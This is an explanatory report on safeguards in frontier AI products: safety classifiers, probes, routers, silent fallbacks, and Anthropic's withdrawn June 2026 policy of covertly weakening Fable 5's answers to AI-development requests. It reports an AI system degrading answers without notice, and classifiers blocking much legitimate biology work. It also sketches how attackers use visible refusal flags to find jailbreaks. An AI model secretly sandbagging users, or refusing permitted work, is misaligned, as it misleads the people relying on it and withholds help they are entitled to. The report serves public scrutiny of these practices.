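# Hidden safeguards and the public verification of frontier AI capability claims

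## The model, the product and the claims made about them

Public verification of AI capability claims means checking, from outside a company, what it publishes about how capable and safe its AI models are. Most readers of those claims use the models through a product, where the company adds safeguards that can block a request, hand it to a different model or weaken the answer. If users can't see these safeguards working, they may mistake the effects of the safeguards, or the output of a different model, for the behavior of the model they meant to test.

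The underlying model is the trained network without any safeguards acting on its inputs or outputs. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The served system is what a user reaches under a model's name. It includes the underlying model and any filters, routing rules, substitute models and standing instructions the company has put around it. A safeguard is any measure a company adds to a served system to prevent misuse.

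### One set of weights, several products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these are two configurations of one new model, with the same weights.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in the safeguards around the weights. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that score requests for risk. According to Anthropic's announcement, when the classifiers at launch linked a request to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it as a fallback. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 users. It also planned to turn off the biology safeguards for selected life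 scientists while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards on.

At least three served systems used the same underlying model, so there was no single answer to how well it could find software flaws. According to Anthropic's summary, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers are not triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they are.

Even the name "Fable 5" can refer to different setups. In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier flags a request, rightly or wrongly, the app automatically falls back to another model. Software developers using Fable 5 directly get a refusal instead, unless they have switched fallback on. The setup also changes over time. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, and records an update to the biology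 classifier in August 2026. A company can make all of these changes without changing the model's weights.

### API, benchmark, system card

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A developer's software sends text to the AI company's servers and gets back a structured record, with separate fields for the answer, the name of the model and the reason the answer ended. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, includes a sample refusal, which arrives as a successful response with no text, a stop reason of "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". Someone typing into a chat window sees none of these fields. Researchers do much of their testing through APIs because a script can send thousands of questions and save every record.

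A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, gives models difficult programming tasks and scores whether the code would meet the standards of a well-maintained commercial codebase. If a fallback model answered a tenth of the tasks, the score partly reflects that model's answers. Testers may have to decide in advance whether to use a fallback. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), has a setting where they can name the model to try when Fable 5's classifiers decline a task.

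A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long and covers subjects from weapons-related knowledge and hacking to ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers similar ground for its current models, including how the company uses them internally. System cards contain most of the detail available to outsiders, but they are a company's account of its own product. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and its card specifies whether each one tested Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cards also change after publication. Anthropic revised its card two days after the June launch because it had changed how one safeguard behaved.

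### Three claims that travel together

Anthropic's launch announcement called Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", described it as safe for general use, and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. These three claims require different evidence, held by different people, although a reader could easily take them as a single claim about the product's quality.

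A capability claim is about what the underlying model can do. To verify one in full, a tester needs the model with its safeguards off, tasks that were not in its training data, and enough time and skill to elicit its best performance. The company and the few outsiders it invites have all of these. One such outsider is SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered a final report on November 13, four days before the public launch. It tested several variants built on the same checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), including one with no biological safeguards. On a test of difficult virology questions, an early variant with the biological classifiers off scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That score excludes questions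 the model refused, and SecureBio warns that such figures do not describe the help available to users under production safeguards.

Ordinary customers could not have repeated that work, because their questions would have triggered the classifiers. But in subjects that the safeguards don't affect, such as most programming, a public product is a fair stand-in for the underlying model, and the model can do at least as much as customers get the product to do.

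A service claim is about what a paying user gets. It can be tested by collecting answers through the same app or API that customers use and recording which model produced each one. Anyone with an account can do this, so the service claim is the easiest of the three for outsiders to test. But each customer sees only their own traffic, and Anthropic's 95% is a share of all users' sessions, which only Anthropic can count. The share also varies greatly with the type of work. A programmer might go weeks without a fallback, while most requests to Fable 5 related to biology and chemistry triggered one at launch, and the current help page advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

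A single table can include both capability claims and service claims. On Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the column for Fable 5.2 shows 76.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark, but a small label under the number reads "Mythos 5.2", the restricted version. Anthropic has disclosed the difference, and it explains in a footnote that scores for its models come from runs with safeguards on unless marked otherwise. A buyer skimming the column could still think the score describes the product on sale.

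A safety claim here is about how well the safeguards prevent harm. Testing it requires skilled people who try to get past the safeguards, for example by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into giving help it should withhold). Evidence of real misuse after release also matters. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that an external bounty program had found no universal jailbreak (a technique that works across many kinds of request) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK AISI had made progress toward one within a brief initial testing window. The AISI's progress is a reason to give the bounty result less weight. One working jailbreak is enough to show that the safeguards can be broken, while the strength of the evidence from 1,000 hours of failed attempts depends on the attackers' skill, which readers of an announcement have little means of judging. Anthropic itself says that preventing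 every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch. Checking whether it catches them would require its monitoring records, which the public cannot see.

Testing only the finished product can also miss a weak safeguard inside it. SecureBio asked variants of GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which is meant to stop customers from buying dangerous sequences. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so a tester with access only to those variants would not have learned that the model's own refusals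 had almost disappeared.

The claims are also in tension, however carefully they are worded. If Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers work as well as Anthropic reports, no Fable customer can confirm what Anthropic says about the hacking ability of the underlying model. A successful safeguard removes the public's evidence about capability in the guarded subjects, where capability matters most to public safety.

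### Four degrees of visibility

When a safeguard does act, the user's chance of knowing about it depends on where the company leaves a trace.

The most open practice is to announce the action in the response. After a fallback in the Claude apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. OpenAI does something similar for its GPT-5.6 models in Codex, its programming tool. When an extra safety check delays a request, the user sees a message about the delay, which may include an option to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently as part of this check.

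Other safeguards leave a trace only in a log or data field. In February 2026 OpenAI was sending some requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, to the older GPT-5.2 when automated monitors flagged possible hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, said that the substitution appeared in API request logs and in a notice in one version of the software, and that notices elsewhere would follow. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, one subscriber reported that the tool had become slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber switched on logging and found the older model's name in the record. This was a form of verification, but it required the user to suspect a change and have some technical skill.

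Anthropic's API has a milder version of this. Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that permit fallback can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Those replies lack the usual handoff marker because no model declined anything on that turn, so the developer has to check the model's name and the usage record to detect the switch. If the developer runs a chat service on the API, the service's customers won't know about the switch unless the developer tells them.

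A company may also describe a safeguard in a document but give users no sign of it when it operates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, explains that the company trained the model so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. The overview does not mention notifying those users. A flagged user would see the refusal but could not tell from it that another customer might have received an answer. Fable 5's original safeguard on frontier AI development, which Anthropic replaced within days of the launch, was a starker case because the weakened answers gave no sign of it, although the system card described it.

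The last kind of safeguard is one that a company does not disclose at all. Few real examples are known because such safeguards are secret, and the closest one was only partly secret. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some of their messages were going to a model they had not chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, published on a personal website, dates the discovery to September 27 and OpenAI's confirmation to the next day. OpenAI had written earlier that month about rerouting conversations in cases of "acute distress", but The Decoder reported that the company now said the routing covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. Willison (2025) reproduces the statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who added that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", though users who did not know about the switch had little reason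 to ask.

A fully hidden safeguard has to be illustrated with a hypothetical case. Suppose a company's classifier flags certain chemistry questions and sends them to a cheaper model, while the data field still shows the expensive model's name and the company doesn't document the practice. The customer couldn't discover the switch from the logs or the system card, so any clue would have to come from the answers themselves.

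### The position in December 2026

The strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and both have safeguards. Fable 5.2 still sends many biology and cybersecurity requests to less capable models. OpenAI has judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its risk framework and the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a system card passage in which OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Both companies offer less restricted models to vetted customers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI began offering security professionals a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026).

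The leading companies also hold stronger models that they have not released. Outsiders learn a little about these models, usually when something has gone wrong. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back the model in September because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Another OpenAI model, which the company has never publicly named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated it, Fortune (2026) reported. The public cannot test such models, so claims about what they can do rest on the word of the company and of any outsiders it has given access.

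## How classifiers and routers decide which model answers

*A PDF Picked My Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a small test of Claude Fable 5. Kaplan works at Origin, which is building software to monitor AI agents. In the test, Kaplan instructed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to use Fable and asked it to summarize a one-page handout on undergraduate biology, but Claude Opus wrote the summary.

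Before that answer, software gathered the text for the model to read, a classifier scored the text, and a router used the score to choose which model would handle the request. Each step can change which model answers, and the user controls only some of the input to each step.

### What the classifiers read

The app can add the earlier conversation, attached files, web search results and anything Claude has stored about the user in memory to the message the user types. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers check all of this material, so content the user didn't type can trigger a fallback. Kaplan got the same result when the biology text was on a web page that the tool fetched itself.

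In Claude Code, a fallback can happen on the first request of a session. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration* guide, that request already includes background on the project, such as its file of standing instructions. If the project contains biology or security material, this background can trigger a classifier before the programmer has asked about either subject.

Kaplan reports single examples, not a rate, and published them about a week before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier, so the same handout might not cause a fallback now. Anthropic's documentation still supports the general point that two people can type the same question and get answers from different models because they have different files open. Anyone trying to repeat a published result therefore needs the surrounding material as well as the question.

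### A cheap screen before a costly check

Checking every request takes computing power, because the classifiers are often language models themselves. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers are named after a "constitution" of written rules about what content to allow, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial conversations for training them.

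*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less compute, which Anthropic built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small, fast classifier scores the user's request together with the answer written so far. The answer goes to the user unless the score rises above a threshold, in which case a larger and more accurate classifier examines the exchange. The system refuses only after this second check.

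The first stage can afford to be overcautious. A false alarm there costs a little computing time, but the customer still gets an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study from Anthropic, give a formula for the cost:

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

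Here *f* is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. The formula leaves out harmful requests because the researchers assume they are a negligible part of real traffic. If the first stage uses a tenth as much compute per request as the second and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the two stages together use a fifth of the compute needed to run the second stage on every request.

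In the first two-stage system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, the screening model was about a third the size of the second classifier and sent it about 10% of traffic. The screen used about 77% of the system's total compute because it ran on every exchange. To save much more, the researchers needed a screen that used less compute.

### Reading the model's activations

They found one in the model's own calculations. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

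*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

In this formula, *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma 3 27B. A probe that covers all 46 of its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Google's 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

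When training the probe, the researchers limited false alarms by averaging its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not be enough to flag a conversation. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The training labels covered whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may open with several innocent sentences, so weighting every token equally would have taught the probe to score innocent openings as suspicious.

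Even so, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In the final system, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checks the exchanges that the probe sends to it. The system then averages the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

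Anthropic tried the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a company records a system's decisions without acting on them. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe passed on about 550 and the full system flagged about 5. The researchers compare four designs:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusal rate on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
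|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and an eighth as much as the earlier two-stage version. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

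How much the refusal rate fell depends on which earlier system is the baseline. In its announcement, Anthropic compares the new system's rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the two-stage system without a probe refused even less often than the new system.

The security ranking is based on small counts. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found fewer than two in as many attempts at the rate for the version without a probe, so the test can't show much difference between those systems.

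Fable 5's safeguards are much broader than the weapons classifier on Sonnet 4.5, and these refusal rates don't carry over from one model to the other. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A screen that needs little compute can practically check every request, but the number of harmless requests it flags depends on where the company sets the threshold and how rare real misuse is.

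### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 sessions (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier detects 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

The classifier flags 950 harmful sessions and 4% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 39,960. Only 2.3% of the 40,910 flagged sessions are harmful. The classifier is right about most sessions, but harmless sessions are so common that a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

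If the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions would rise only to 2.4%. Reducing false alarms would raise it more. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If false alarms in the example fell by the same proportion, to 5,994, about 14% of flagged sessions would be harmful. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

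False alarms are also concentrated among certain users. Suppose 50,000 of the million sessions involve biology or security, and all the flags fall on those sessions. The classifier would then flag about four in five of them, while about 96% of all sessions would not be flagged. The company could accurately report that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback, even if a biologist found the product nearly useless. Kaplan, whose coding agents start by reading a store of past research notes, writes that "it feels like I can barely use Fable."

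OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity monitor that also has two stages. The first stage checks only whether a text is about cybersecurity. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content falls into one of OpenAI's high-risk categories.

OpenAI tested the reasoning model for recall, the share of risky items it catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. On user prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision was 37.1%. On model responses, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%, so about three in four flagged responses were not high-risk. The test set was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and examples that an earlier version had missed. Precision on ordinary traffic could be higher because the cases are easier, or lower because risky requests are rarer. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous interactions.

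Anthropic similarly argues that one successful misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It therefore included a safety margin, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. In the example above, there are about 42 false alarms for every harmful session caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the harmful session could do and how much each false alarm inconveniences the user. A fallback reduces the inconvenience, because a decent answer from Opus is more useful than a refusal. It also makes a broad safeguard easier for a company to accept.

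A published false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without the rule that defines a correct flag. Anthropic's rules cover dual-use requests, which could serve beneficial or harmful ends and include much of virology and toxicology. When a vaccine researcher asks such a question, the classifier is supposed to flag it even though the researcher means no harm, so the flag doesn't count as a false positive. This helps explain why Anthropic, in September 2026, listed biology among the categories where it measures few false positives while still advising professional biologists against using Fable.

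### From a flag to an answer

The simplest way to handle a flagged request is to refuse it. Anthropic refuses attempts to extract Fable's internal reasoning and does not pass them to another model. Because the classifiers keep scoring while the model writes, a refusal can also cut off an answer partway through.

A fallback can happen in the middle of an answer. If a developer's program receives text through the API as the model writes it, the substitute continues from the text already sent. One reply can then begin with Fable's words and end with Opus's, with a marker in the data where the model changes. If the program waits for the complete answer, the API discards the partial text and the substitute starts again.

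One fallback can also affect later requests. In Claude Code, the first flagged biology request moves the session from Fable to Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers but no fallback model for biology, so further flagged requests end in refusals unless the user switches models.

A silent limit keeps the same model but weakens the answer, as Fable 5 at first did for some requests about AI development.

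Anthropic's visible safeguards for Fable vary by product:

| | Claude apps | Claude API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default after a flag | The app sends most flagged requests to an Opus model | The API returns a refusal | The tool sends most flagged requests to an Opus model |
| Other settings | The user can have the conversation pause instead | The developer can turn on fallback, using Anthropic's recommended model or a list of up to three | The user can ask for a choice each time |
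| Trace of a fallback | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered | The model's name and a record of each attempt | A notice in the session transcript |
| Later requests | Opus keeps answering until the user switches back | With fallback on, the substitute may answer directly for about an hour | The session stays on the substitute until the user switches back |

A benchmark run through the API with default settings would therefore record refusals where a person in the app would get answers from Opus.

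The table doesn't cover Claude Code when companies use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. There, the tool switches models only if it can identify both models, and otherwise it returns a refusal. The August update to the biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platform before those services, so for a time customers using the same model under the same name had different safeguards.

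Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own conversation. If a classifier flags the subagent's request, another model may do that part while the main session stays on Fable. Anthropic says the transcript notice appears in the main conversation, so a programmer who checks only the main session's model could miss the switch.

The user's account can also make a difference. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic says it is refining those safeguards partly by taking into account "a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't list there. If these signals affect individual decisions, two customers could send identical material and get different results, and neither could find out why by comparing prompts.

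### OpenAI's routing, from ChatGPT to Codex

OpenAI routed requests between models before it introduced its cybersecurity safeguards. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that, according to Kaplan, chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each prompt. That router was a general product feature. The following month, users discovered that OpenAI was also rerouting sensitive conversations as a safeguard. A user who notices only a change in the answers can't easily tell which kind of routing caused it.

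In February 2026 OpenAI applied routing to cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI's launch announcement of February 5, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), includes a line about the rerouting to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that the company's monitoring might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted the system.

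OpenAI had disclosed the policy from the start, but it did not notify most users when the policy affected them. Verifying their identity with OpenAI was supposed to restore users' access to the newer model. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber who found GPT-5.2 in a log on February 12 later added that the switching had come back even after they verified.

The early checks applied largely to whole accounts. OpenAI's monitor contributed to a running risk record for each user, which could lead to warnings, restrictions or a ban. A programmer whose past work looked suspicious could therefore lose access to the stronger model for other work too. OpenAI acknowledged that its identity-verification program would not suit everyone, and said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

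Some of the flags were wrong. OpenAI said its system might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and gave users a command for reporting mistakes. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse and that the company seemed to have fixed it. Another user complained in the OpenAI community forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that false triggers were locking people out.

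These complaints show that some users believed the system had wrongly flagged them, but not how many users it wrongly flagged. OpenAI said it expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected. As the calculation above shows, that could be true even if most of the flagged users had done nothing wrong.

In its API, OpenAI may instead respond to suspicious activity by temporarily cutting off access to its most cyber-capable models, after which requests return an error, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. If a business hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access because of one person's activity. Losing access is more disruptive than a switch to GPT-5.2, but the customer at least knows that the chosen model didn't answer.

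The extra safety checks for GPT-5.6 in Codex can depend on the account as well as the request. If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that the system considers risky, OpenAI says the checks may temporarily run on every request from that account. Testing the model on a long series of biology questions could therefore slow, or occasionally block, a researcher's unrelated work on the same account.

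## The silent limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, its announcement listed three areas in which classifiers could hand a request to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. "Users will be informed whenever this occurs," Anthropic wrote. The system card, published the same day, added a fourth safeguard on page 13 of 319. If a request was aimed at frontier LLM development (building large language models to rival the strongest ones), Fable would still answer, but less well than it could have, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

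The promise in the announcement was accurate, because it covered only fallbacks and the fourth safeguard didn't use one. Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95% of sessions with no fallback, which is harder to reconcile with the card. Silently weakened sessions had no fallback, so they would have counted among the sessions with full performance. There were probably few such sessions, but someone who read only the announcement had no reason to suspect any.

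A commenter quoted the paragraph in a Hacker News thread about Anthropic's card 52 minutes after the thread opened.

### How to weaken an answer

Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph, but several writers copied it first. They include Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), which appeared the day after the launch. Anthropic gave examples of the work it wanted to limit: building the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training, spreading training across many machines, and designing chips for AI. It also gave examples of how it would limit Fable's effectiveness:

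- Prompt modification changes the text the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's activations while it runs, pushing the output toward or away from some kind of behavior.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small number of weights, often added to the model for the purpose, and leaves most or all of the original weights unchanged.

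Anthropic listed these methods as examples and did not specify which it was using at launch. With any of them, Fable 5 still produces the answer. In February, a subscriber discovered OpenAI's rerouting by finding GPT-5.2's name in a log, but the same check on a weakened Fable answer would have shown the expected name. PEFT would also complicate the statement that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, because a limited request could pass through trained adjustments that a Mythos user's request would not.

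Anthropic expected these methods to have little effect on Fable's behavior beyond making it less useful for developing frontier models. In the revised card's discussion of the model's possible welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the methods caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what it calls "apparent distress". It then tracked distress using outward signs and probes of the model's activations, and found no increase with the version it launched.

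The reasoning failures matter to users whether or not a model can be distressed, because they show that trying to limit a model in one kind of work can disrupt it in ways the developer did not intend. Anthropic's reassurance about the launched version is about distress, and the passage gives no figure for how often the model's reasoning still failed.

### The share of traffic

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The copies of the original paragraph agree on both numbers, but later accounts vary. Ready's post *claude fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if youre a competitor*, which drew Willison's attention to the paragraph, gives the first figure as 0.03% of developers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) correctly gives it as a share of traffic but omits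 the figure for organizations.

As with the visible classifiers, a small overall share could hide a large effect on a few customers. Suppose all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations used Fable as much as the average customer. The safeguard would then have affected 30% of their traffic (0.03% divided by 0.1%). If they used Fable ten times as much, which is plausible for companies that build AI, it would have affected 3%.

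The estimate also combines correct and mistaken flags, and only Anthropic had the data to check it. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on Twitter confidently claimed the true rate must be much higher. They could not show this, and Anthropic had published nothing that would disprove it.

### Withholding help and hiding it

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* separates two sources of the anger that followed. Anthropic was withholding its best model from some AI research, and it was not telling the people affected.

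Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the withholding in a post that Goldman quotes. He argued that Anthropic was still using its top model for its own frontier research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried. The frontier would keep advancing, he said, and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would hold back AI work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. Anthropic's examples of what it was targeting did not include medical AI, but nobody outside the company could check whether the classifier was limited to those examples.

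Anthropic gave two reasons for withholding help. It worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe those risks were. It also said that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that the terms would not stop the companies most willing to break them. The terms don't show what the safeguard covered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's consumer terms count developing "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" as a competing use, which would include a student's project.

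Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy gave new credibility to the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. The policy alone doesn't show whether that is true, because a company could want to limit its rivals either because it thinks they are reckless or because it fears losing customers to them. Mowshowitz suspects both motives played a part and considers both legitimate.

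Mowshowitz also sees a tension between the policy and the rest of the card. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its risk threshold for automated AI research, yet considered the model useful enough to keep away from competitors. These positions can be consistent. Anthropic explains its judgment by saying that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing its researchers and that AI has not doubled the pace of its progress, but a much smaller speed-up could still be worth denying to a rival. Still, readers could easily take the low rating to mean that the model helped little with AI research, and the safeguard suggests that Anthropic thought otherwise.

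Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its cybersecurity and biology classifiers, frustrating as they were, because users were notified when they triggered. The hidden safeguard gave no such notice, and Lambert called a model that becomes less capable without its user being told "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well, a change Anthropic made two days later.

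Ready describes the problem from an ordinary software business's point of view. Many companies now adapt and run their own small language models, so the boundary between frontier research and normal product development is getting harder to draw. If Claude gives such a company bad advice, the company can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction applied.

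An example with invented numbers illustrates how this uncertainty extends to answers the safeguard didn't affect. Suppose an engineer sends Fable 1,000 difficult requests. The safeguard affects 10 of them and spoils 5 of the answers. Fable also gets 10% of the other 990 wrong on its own, which adds 99 bad answers. The safeguard therefore caused only about one in twenty of the bad answers. But the engineer doesn't know which ones, or even that the proportion is so low, and so has some reason to suspect the safeguard in all 104.

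### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change through its ClaudeDevs account at 5:56 a.m. UTC on June 11. Some accounts date it to June 10 because it was still late evening in California. According to ClaudeDevs, as reported in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 from that week, and users would see a notice each time, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason. The company apologized and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

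The revised system card has a changelog dated June 11, in which Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier version described different safeguards. The changelog lists the edits but does not reproduce the old paragraph, so readers need a copy made at the time to see all of what Anthropic first wrote.

| | Original card, June 9 | Revised card, June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable 5 gives a less effective answer | An Opus model answers in the apps; the API refuses by default |
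| Notice to the user | None | A notice naming the model in the apps; a reason for the refusal in the API |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No estimate |
| Work that should be largely unaffected | The vast majority of coding | The vast majority of AI development and research |

Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models under the original safeguard. The footnote was part of a discussion of the risk that a model might undermine research at other AI developers, which Anthropic assesses in its own models. Anthropic had been checking that its model would not do this on its own while deliberately making the model less useful for some of the same work. Anthropic chose this limit and published it, but a researcher at another developer would have had as much trouble noticing it as noticing a model that undermined their research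 on its own.

The visible version had been public only briefly when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 on June 12 because of a separate problem, a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored the model worldwide on July 1.

After the reversal, Interconnects added a note that praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Mowshowitz reports that Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had done the right thing once it understood how much people cared. The reversal did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic could still use the full model for its own research, while outside developers whose requests triggered the classifier would still get a weaker one.

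### The case for a hidden safeguard

ClaudeDevs gave a practical reason for originally hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

A visible flag shows an attacker whether an attempt has worked, so the attacker can keep changing the request until the flag no longer appears. This is easy to automate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method published by the UK AISI that uses such feedback to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. To withstand such attacks, a visible classifier needs a wide safety margin, which causes more false alarms.

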